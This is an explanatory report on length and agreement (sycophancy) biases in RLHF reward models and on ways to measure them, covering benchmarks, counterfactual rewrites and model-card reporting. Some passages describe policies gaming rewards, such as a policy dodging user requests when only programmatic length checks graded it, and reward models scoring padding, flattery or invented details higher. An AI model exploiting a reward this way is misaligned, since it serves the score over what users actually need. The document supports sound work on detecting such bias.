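# Length and Sycophancy Biases in Reward Models, and How to Document Them in a Model Card

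## What is a reward model, and when does a preference of its count as a bias?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores in training to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is vulnerable because people's choices between answers correlate with many things besides quality, and a network that learns from those choices can learn to favor any of them. Researchers have closely studied two of these, the length of an answer and its agreement with what the user already believes.

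A model card is a short, structured document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the company's cards as overviews of how it designed and evaluated each model. For a reward model, that overview should include the features of an answer that affect the score when they shouldn't.

### From choices to a score

Training starts from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the better answer. In the classic setup, a paid annotator reads both answers and picks one. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but that developers mostly discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred. The label also only compares the two answers, so both may be wrong.

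Some preference data involves no annotators, and "preference" means something different from one dataset to the next. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in RLHF, used three datasets. In the first, people compared long answers to factual questions. In the second, the labels came from upvotes on the technical forum StackExchange. In the third, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the worse one.

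To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then adjust the network until chosen answers tend to outscore rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

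Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, each answer has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a predicted 73% chance. Training raises the probability that this formula assigns to the annotators' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

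The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences for that prompt unchanged. Because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, the data don't determine this constant, and it can vary from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains, noting that if the data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the scores give no basis for ranking a poem against a program.

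*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, reports the scores that a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave to answers in three preference datasets. The *rejected* answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while the *chosen* answers averaged 9.60 in HelpSteer3 and −4.23 in HH-RLHF. These scores don't show that the rejected Arena answers are better than the chosen answers in the other two datasets, and Chang and colleagues warn against reading them that way. The chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens (word fragments) in Arena Human Preference and 79 in HH-RLHF. Anyone who pooled the three datasets would see scores rise steeply with length, but could not tell how much of the rise came from arbitrary constants in the scores.

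### What developers do with the score

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score highly, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the version they started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise, for each prompt, as

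average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference policy. A larger β weakens the penalty for this movement. In theory, the exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 1, if one answer scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The rescaling also cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so it doesn't matter here that the scores have no fixed zero.

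The arbitrary constant can do harm elsewhere. The final Rufus-Air run lowers the reward of overlong answers only if their raw score is positive. Whether a score is positive depends partly on that constant, so two equally padded answers to different prompts may get different treatment for no good reason.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the score. It draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. Like β above, N controls how strongly the score influences the output, because the top answer tends to score higher when there are more candidates.

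Developers also use reward models to filter or compare training data and to evaluate finished models. Chang and colleagues used the same Skywork model to score the candidate datasets, supply the reward during training and track progress on held-out prompts. They state that the progress curve shows the reward they were optimising, and they report benchmark results separately. They are right to do both, because if a reward model scores long answers too highly, its held-out scores will rise as the answers get longer, even if the answers are no better.

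Rewards can also come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they take little compute, return the same score every time and are harder to exploit than a learned approximation. But a policy can exploit programs too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight language model from the company Reflection, describes a policy that avoided the user's actual request when only a program checked constraints such as length or required vocabulary, so the team added a language model as a second check.

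That second check uses a language model as a judge. The judge is a general-purpose model that takes written instructions and one or more answers, and writes a verdict. It needs no training on preference data. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies a version in which the judge returns a yes or no on each rubric item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts.

Judges and reward models now overlap. A generative reward model writes out a verdict, as a judge does, but its developers have trained or calibrated it on human preferences. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters this way, to compare every pair of answers that the policy wrote to a prompt. This report includes such models because their output becomes a number that stands for human preference, and they can have the same biases as other reward models. One way to get that number,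 which *RRC* (2026) takes as its baseline, is to read off the probability of the token that names the preferred answer. The Beam team found that preference signals of this sort saturated during training and gave nearly the full reward for trivial differences. They settled on a five-level verdict against a fixed comparison answer, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

### Where learned reward models are still at work

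Correctness checks have largely made reward models obsolete for mathematics and code. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that such problems no longer need a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage without one, because every prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check and the team wanted to keep a learned reward's noise out of the training signal. But the first work also points out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, returned to supervised and preference-based training in its final stages to fix its use of language.

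General assistants get many requests that no program can grade, and several of the detailed training recipes from 2026 reserve a learned reward for these. Chang and colleagues train on it in the last of eight stages, after mathematics, code and tool use, because it is the reward most open to exploitation and training on it late shortens the model's exposure to it. The stage raised the model's win rate against a fixed older model on creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by another language model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also places RLHF after the stages with checkable rewards. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) trains a separate "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, with a generative reward model and newly collected preference data. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), rule-based programs grade logic and code, while a generative reward model grades tasks that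 have no checkable answer.

Developers of closed models disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training. This is consistent with using a reward model but doesn't establish that there was one, since a developer can also train a policy directly on preference pairs.

These teams are still concerned about length. Reflection penalized answers in proportion to their length because, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the reward model preferred longer responses. Rufus-Air, Step 3.5 Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 also have length controls, but these are weaker evidence of a biased reward model because there are other reasons to want short answers. Short answers take less compute to generate, and Chang and colleagues saw answers lengthen over earlier training stages, before they used their reward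 model.

### When a preference is a bias

As shorthand, a reward model "prefers" the answer it scores higher. It has to score some answers higher than others, so a preference is not a fault in itself.

Longer answers are often better because they contain more. Singhal and colleagues, whose results give strong reason to suspect length, grant that it "may be a legitimate feature" to optimise. How much people want can also change. Reflection collected fresh human ratings every two weeks and found that coverage of the request mattered most in people's judgements of early, weak versions of Beam. With later, stronger versions, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A reward model fitted once to the early ratings would presumably have kept rewarding coverage that people no longer wanted.

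Agreeing with the user can also be correct. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is right, the model should say yes. So a correlation between score and length, or between score and agreement, doesn't by itself prove bias. A good reward model would also show one if longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, were usually better.

A more useful test is to change the feature while keeping correctness fixed, and see whether the score changes. Suppose a prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One answer gives 100 °C. Another gives 100 °C, repeats it in different words, and adds that this is the temperature at which water boils. If the second answer scores higher, the reward model has a length bias, meaning that length changes the score even when correctness and usefulness stay the same. A reward model that lowers an answer's score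 merely because of its word count is also biased. Padding can make an answer less useful by wasting the reader's time, so a slightly lower score for the padded answer may be fair, but a higher score is much harder to justify.

Testing for a bias toward agreement needs more care, because when the user is mistaken, changing a response from agreement to disagreement also changes it from wrong to right. The test can instead keep both answers fixed and change the user's message. Suppose a reward model scores "Canberra" 2 points above "Sydney" when the user asks a neutral question about Australia's capital. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that lead to an 88% preference. Then the user adds that they are fairly sure it's Sydney. The correct answer is still Canberra, so if the lead shrinks to half a point, or 62%, the user's opinion has shifted the preference toward the wrong answer, even though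 the right one still scores higher. The test compares leads rather than raw scores because scores for different prompts may be offset by different amounts.

This is agreement bias, a higher score for endorsing the user's stated view when that view is wrong. The neutral question also tests for a simple lack of knowledge. If a reward model favours Sydney when nobody has expressed an opinion, its error is a failure of competence, which Shapira and colleagues exclude from their definition of sycophancy.

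Calling a reward model's preference a bias means judging it by the correctness and usefulness of the answer, rather than by how well it predicts human choices. There is a fair objection to this, because reward models are trained to predict what people choose. If annotators like hearing that they are right, a reward model that favors agreement may have made no mistake by the standard of its training data. Shapira and colleagues point out that a programmed correctness check that rewards agreement with an error is misspecified, whereas the same preference in a learned reward comes from the people who gave the feedback. A reward model can therefore predict held-out human choices very well and still do poorly at favoring correct and useful answers.

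### Two meanings of "proxy"

"Proxy" is a common term in work on reward models. Lambert uses it for the reward model as a whole, which stands in for what people want. In discussions of bias, it has two narrower meanings that are worth distinguishing.

A reward model uses length as a proxy for quality if its score responds to length itself rather than to the quality that length usually accompanies. It can use agreement with the user as a proxy in the same way.

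The other concerns the people doing the testing. Shapira and colleagues study agreement with false beliefs, but they note that other researchers also count emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement, acceptance of the user's framing and undeserved praise as sycophancy. Much of this can't be checked against facts. For example, telling someone that their mediocre poem is wonderful is flattery, but there is no fact to look up. Reflection's rating scheme for Beam makes a similar distinction, with accuracy under "correctness" and sycophancy under "tone". A test with false claims is an attractive proxy for sycophancy in the wider sense because anyone can mark it, but a reward model could get a perfect score on it and still rate flattery too highly.

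## How do you measure whether a reward model is biased?

The easiest tests use scores and word counts that a developer already has. Others need new answers that vary in length or agreement with the user but not in correctness. The most informative of these also need people to judge the same answers.

### Correlating the score with length

A developer can score a few thousand answers, count their words and correlate the two. The result depends heavily on whether the calculation pools all prompts or compares only answers to the same prompt. Take two prompts with two answers each:

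| Prompt | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 |
| A | 150 | 0.8 |
| B | 400 | 3.0 |
| B | 450 | 2.8 |

The correlation over all four answers is +0.97, but for each prompt the longer answer scores 0.2 lower, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. The positive pooled correlation comes entirely from the gap between the prompts, which may only reflect the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one, because best-of-N and, in theory, reinforcement learning depend only on how answers to the same prompt compare. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score from those of its answers, then correlating the results, gives the within-prompt correlation over many prompts.

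Published figures are often pooled across prompts. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and concludes that length was not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions. That may be right, but a pooled correlation of 0.31 can neither confirm it nor rule it out. A better clue is that the reward model chose the longest of the five answers for 30.8% of the prompts, when chance would give 20%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually check a length correction against a pooled statistic, so a correction that looks successful may not help when the reward model picks among answers to one prompt.

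Even a within-prompt correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the content that the extra words add. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a very careful analysis of this kind, compares medical answers to the same question ranked by the same language-model judge, and adjusts for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better in one dataset and up to 3.00 places better in another. But a medical answer that is twice as long may also cover more of what a patient needs to know.

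People also tend to rate longer answers higher. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature of the answers, after adjusting for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. The strength of this preference depends on the prompt. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that an answer one standard deviation longer than the other is preferred 60% of the time on some prompts and 66% on others. A reward model whose scores rise with length might therefore be reflecting people's preferences accurately.

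### How often the longer answer wins

Another quick test is to examine the reward model's training data instead of the model itself. You apply the rule "pick the longer answer" to every preference pair and count how often it matches the label. If the rule is right 60% of the time, a reward model could get 60% of the pairs right using length alone.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared four preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were 13% to 36% longer on average. Such averages give only a rough idea of the rule's accuracy, since a few very long answers can raise them.

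If picking the longer output predicts the labels with high accuracy, that doesn't prove the labels are biased. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a language model wrote outputs of deliberately different quality, and picking the longer one identified the better one in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 66.9% for human judges. The rule beat the judges only because the better outputs were longer. The study then regenerated weaker outputs until they were longer than the excellent ones, and asked annotators to judge the pairs again. The paper acknowledges that this still doesn't isolate length bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and regenerating it may change its quality in other ways.

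In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench, an older benchmark of labeled pairs, by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, was right on 95.1% of the pairs where the longer answer was better and 77.9% of those where the shorter one was. A smaller model, GRM-gemma2-2B, scored 89.9% and 89.3%. Pairs with a shorter right answer might be harder, but then the second model should have struggled with them too. The models' overall accuracies, 86.7% and 89.0%, barely reflect this difference.

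### What the public benchmarks test

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how a reward model's accuracy changes when the correct or the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It contains correct and incorrect answers to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which the styles match. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does. Among the general-knowledge prompts, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones average 406.

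In 2024 the highest-scoring model on the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, and the model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

The overall average can hide a bias completely, as results from Shinoda and colleagues show. They applied two corrections to FsfairX. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates and subtracts the part of each score that is due to length.

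| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The first and last rows have the same overall accuracy, but the unmodified model favors the elaborate answer, while the corrected one overcorrects and favors the plain answer.

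Hard accuracy isn't a pure measure of length bias either. Only one of its three comparisons, between a concise correct answer and a detailed plain-text wrong one, changes length without changing formatting. That comparison and its reverse, between a concise wrong answer and a detailed plain-text correct one, measure length bias better than the overall hard score. The concise versions are also summaries, so they leave out content as well as padding.

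*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has no such style control. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and "ties". Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score, so guessing earns 25%. Prompts in the ties domain, such as one asking for a color of the rainbow, have several right answers. For these prompts, the reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

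The ties domain comes closest to a bias test, since a model that scores "red" far above "green" prefers it for reasons unrelated to quality. But no domain varies length while holding content fixed, and none adds a user's opinion to the prompt. Surface features also predict some of the benchmark's own labels. *UNMASK* (2026) used an automated search and found that length still predicted labels in the ties domain, with an odds ratio of 2.0. In the safety domain, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. A reward model that relies on such cues could therefore score higher on the benchmark.

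A high benchmark score predicts how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the results correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the correlation mostly disappeared. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies, and some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. When Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label training pairs, the model with the best benchmark averages often produced worse-aligned policies than smaller models with bias corrections.

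### Counterfactual pairs

Researchers can test a reward model for bias by comparing its scores on a counterfactual pair, two versions of the same answer that differ as far as possible only in the feature being tested. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so a gap between their scores could have several causes.

Length bias is fairly easy to measure on math problems, because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. For each of a set of grade-school problems, Fein and colleagues had a language model write a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). They then measured how often the reward model scored each correct solution above the incorrect one. If length has no effect, the two rates match. A higher rate for the verbose solution means the model rewards length, and a lower rate means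 it penalizes length; both occur in practice.

For most other questions, researchers ask a language model to rewrite an answer so that only the chosen feature changes. The rewrite rarely changes that feature alone. It also fixes typos, smooths the grammar and shifts the tone, and those changes affect the reward model's score too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. To test length, start from a short answer and ask for a longer version. Then ask the rewriter to make that longer version short again, and compare the two rewrites:

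effect of length = score of the long rewrite − score of the rewrite shortened again

The original drops out of the comparison. If the rewriter tidies everything it touches, both remaining versions are tidy, and the tidying cancels.

In one example, Reber and colleagues measure the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which shouldn't matter at all. A review full of typos began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. The rewriter changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the initial "It" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. When they added more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate drifted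 steadily away from zero, as did a plain comparison of averages, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the reward must be the sum of one part that depends on the feature and another that depends on the side effects. The first assumption is questionable for length. When lengthening an answer, the rewriter may add facts that it wouldn't remove when shortening one. Those facts then appear in only one of the two versions, so their effect on the reward doesn't cancel. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and recommend reading samples.

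The estimate can also depend on whether the rewrites lengthen short answers or shorten long ones, so a reported effect should come with the direction of the rewrite. On several leading reward models of the time, the double-rewrite estimate of length's effect was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. This gap is a good reason to distrust a length effect estimated without counterfactual pairs. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mostly an artifact of the plain comparison, which is too strong as a general conclusion given the FsfairX results above and later tests.

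### The human rate is the baseline

Suppose a reward model prefers the longer version in 60% of such pairs. Whether that rate is too high depends on how often people prefer the longer version. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

They tested five features, with 100 questions for each: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For vagueness they used research questions about language technology, and for sycophancy they generated questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy". GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature again, following RATE. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The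 judges were online workers for four of the features and the researchers themselves for vagueness, which needed expertise.

The study reports two statistics. Over N pairs, with r for the reward model's score:

skew rate = (1/N) × the number of pairs where r(exaggerated version) > r(base version)

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × the number of pairs where the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions

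The four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the models' skew rate was 47.5%, but people chose the jargon-heavy version only 20.9% of the time. The models' skew rate in favor of structured answers was 89.5%, but people liked those answers about as much, and miscalibration was 12.6%, the lowest of the five features. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased model. By that standard, these models would appear to have no bias toward jargon and a strong bias toward structure.

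Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. "Sycophancy" here means agreeable wording, because the rewriting prompt asked GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. A reward model could pass this test of tone and still favor responses that agree with a user's factual errors.

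Miscalibration can be high even when the skew rates match. If people prefer the exaggerated version in one half of the pairs and the reward model prefers it in the other half, both have a skew rate of 50% but they disagree on every pair. Sycophancy was a milder case, with close skew rates but 40.6% miscalibration.

Miscalibration also includes disagreement among the annotators. For length, their agreement rate was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so they were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous on one pair in four, although these annotators could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The majority vote on a single length pair is therefore weak evidence, and no reward model could be expected to match it every time. The human rate over all the pairs is more reliable because errors on individual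 pairs partly average out.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the size of the change in each feature with which version was preferred. The average correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models'. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign is more important because it shows that the models tended to favor these features while people slightly disfavored them.

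One possible source of these biases is the models' training data. Among 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one of the two answers was structured, the label favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the label favored it 54.4% of the time. Even that small a preference could teach a reward model to favor jargon, but the data alone doesn't show that it did, since the labels may reflect other qualities that technical answers tend to have.

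### Attaching an interval

A skew rate is an estimate from a sample of pairs, so it needs a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Zhang and colleagues tested each formatting feature on 200 pairs of responses, and the reward model OffsetBias scored the version with a link higher 62% of the time. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a confidence interval of 55% to 69%. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 pairs.

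That interval excludes 0.50, but the human rate also has a margin. Suppose people judged 100 such pairs and chose the link in 55 of them, a rate of 0.55 with a margin of about 0.10. If the two samples are independent, the margin of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The difference is 0.07 with a margin of 0.12, so the reward model might not differ from people. When people and the reward model judge the same pairs, computing the difference pair by pair is better and usually gives a narrower interval.

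The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If 200 pairs come from only 50 prompts, pairs from the same prompt will tend to give similar results, and the margin will be too small. The standard remedy is to bootstrap by prompt, which means drawing 50 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all their pairs, and recomputing the skew rate. This is repeated a few thousand times, and the reported range is the one that holds the middle 95% of the results. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* groups its intervals by question for the same reason.

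In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by retraining. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the original chosen answer. With 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew rate and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores barely changed.

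The results for single features are less certain:

| Feature | Change in skew rate, points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
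| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. For length, the models chose the longer version less often, but there is no good evidence that they agreed with people more often. For structure and sycophancy, the point estimates got worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models' skew rates had not been above people's to begin with. GPT-4o also wrote both the training examples and the test pairs from much the same instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's rewriting. Good results on a fixed set of answers can't guarantee that a bias is fixed, because a policy in training will write answers that aren't in the set.

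### Adding the user's opinion

The earlier example about Australia's capital showed the basic test for agreement bias, which compares a neutral prompt with one where the user suggests the wrong answer. A fuller test adds a third prompt where the user suggests the right answer. The wrong suggestion measures regressive agreement, which means siding with a mistaken user. The right suggestion measures progressive agreement and also detects a reward model that has learned to contradict users whatever they say.

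The neutral version is needed to interpret the other two. Suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 questions correctly when the user expresses no opinion, but favors the wrong answer on 45 when the user suggests it. If those 45 include the 30 it already ranked incorrectly, the user's opinion changed the ranking on only 15 of the 70 it had right, or 21%. Reporting only that the model favors the mistaken user's answer 45% of the time would overstate the effect of the user's opinion.

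So the test should keep only the questions that the reward model gets right without a suggestion. Similarly, when Fein and colleagues test how reward models score hedged answers ("I'm not entirely sure, but..."), they separate the results for questions where the model ranks the plain answers correctly from those where it doesn't.

The filter removes the questions on which the reward model is least certain. A user's opinion may affect its rankings of these most, so the report should state how many questions remained. The filter also keeps some questions that the model got right by a small margin, and almost any change to the prompt will flip a few of those. A good control is a fourth version of the prompt that adds an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, of about the same length as the suggestion. If that flips 5% of the rankings and the wrong suggestion flips 21%, roughly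 16 percentage points are due to the opinion.

Counting flips misses cases like the Canberra one, where the right answer's lead shrinks but doesn't disappear. Even then, the policy learns from a weaker signal, so the average change in the lead should be reported next to the flip rate.

The answers are also best written without praise for the user. If the wrong answer begins "You're absolutely right!", a higher score could come from the agreement or from the cheerful opening, and you can't tell which from the test.

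### Searching for biases that nobody has named

All of these tests start from a feature that someone already suspects, so they can miss biases that no one has thought of. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, works from a list of seven features, including length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to search for biases. It tests each feature on counterfactual pairs, which are versions of an answer with and without the feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average, but a strong language model acting as judge prefers the version without it more often than not. The search starts with prompts on one topic and answers from several open models. A language model reads the answers and their scores, then proposes features that seem to go with high scores. Another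 model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature, and the reward model and the judge evaluate the resulting pairs. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

A search like this tries so many features that some will look like biases by chance. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues test the remaining candidates on new prompts, use rewriters from three different companies, and apply a stricter significance threshold when there are more candidates. They ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then the highest-scoring model on RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of these held up in a final test on unseen prompts.

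Strangely, the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words, which the search discovered by accident. The first proposal was spelling errors, because one sampled answer contained a typo, but these lowered the score. After two rounds of variation, the proposal had become extra spacing, which raised it. More worryingly, when questions were about events that never happened, adding specific invented details to the answers raised the score by 2.52 points on average. A lead of that size corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the judge preferred the version with these details only 16% of the time.

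A bias can also be limited to certain kinds of prompts. The same reward model favored bold text across a broad mix of prompts, but it favored lists only when users asked for how-to guides. A test on general prompts would have missed the preference for lists.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, from 50 pairs of answers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to guide the search for answers it scores wrongly, again without a list of features.

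Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model to see what their search would miss. The search's first step usually found a bias when some of the sampled answers had the relevant feature and others didn't, but it did worse when nearly all or almost none had it.

The search has further gaps for length and agreement. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to change an answer's length much, so that other effects would be easier to isolate, which makes the search poorly suited to finding a plain length bias. The search also counts a feature as a bias only if the judge model rates answers worse for having it. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored agreeable wording much more than people did. Those judges were older models than the one Wang and colleagues used, but if a newer judge shares that preference, the search will discard flattery as harmless.

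## Do reward models favour longer answers?

Reward models tested in 2023 strongly favoured longer answers. Results for current models are mixed. Several of the best now score a correct mathematical solution lower when it is padded, but some of these models still tend to score longer answers higher on open-ended requests.

### The 2023 finding

Two groups described the bias in October 2023. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers and found that the scores it gave to 4,000 answers rose with length. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent success of RLHF came from length.

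Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons of answers to factual questions), Stack (StackExchange upvotes) and RLCD (pairs that a language model was instructed to write). All three reward models started from Llama-7B, a small open language model. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers and measured the correlation between the answers' scores and lengths. Averaged across prompts, the correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

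The training labels favour longer answers much less than the reward models do. The label prefers the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, yet reward correlated most strongly with length on WebGPT. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the two answers' scores stayed close, which suggests that the models never learned what made one answer better. When a model was confident, it had usually picked the longer answer, even when that was wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, had an outsized effect on training.

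They then trained policies against these reward models, and both scores and answer length increased. To separate the two, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
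| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain that remains | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The share that came from other changes was 2%, but this figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. In a second run, a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15%. The share was higher on Stack, perhaps partly because its answers were already near the length limit when training began and had little room to grow.

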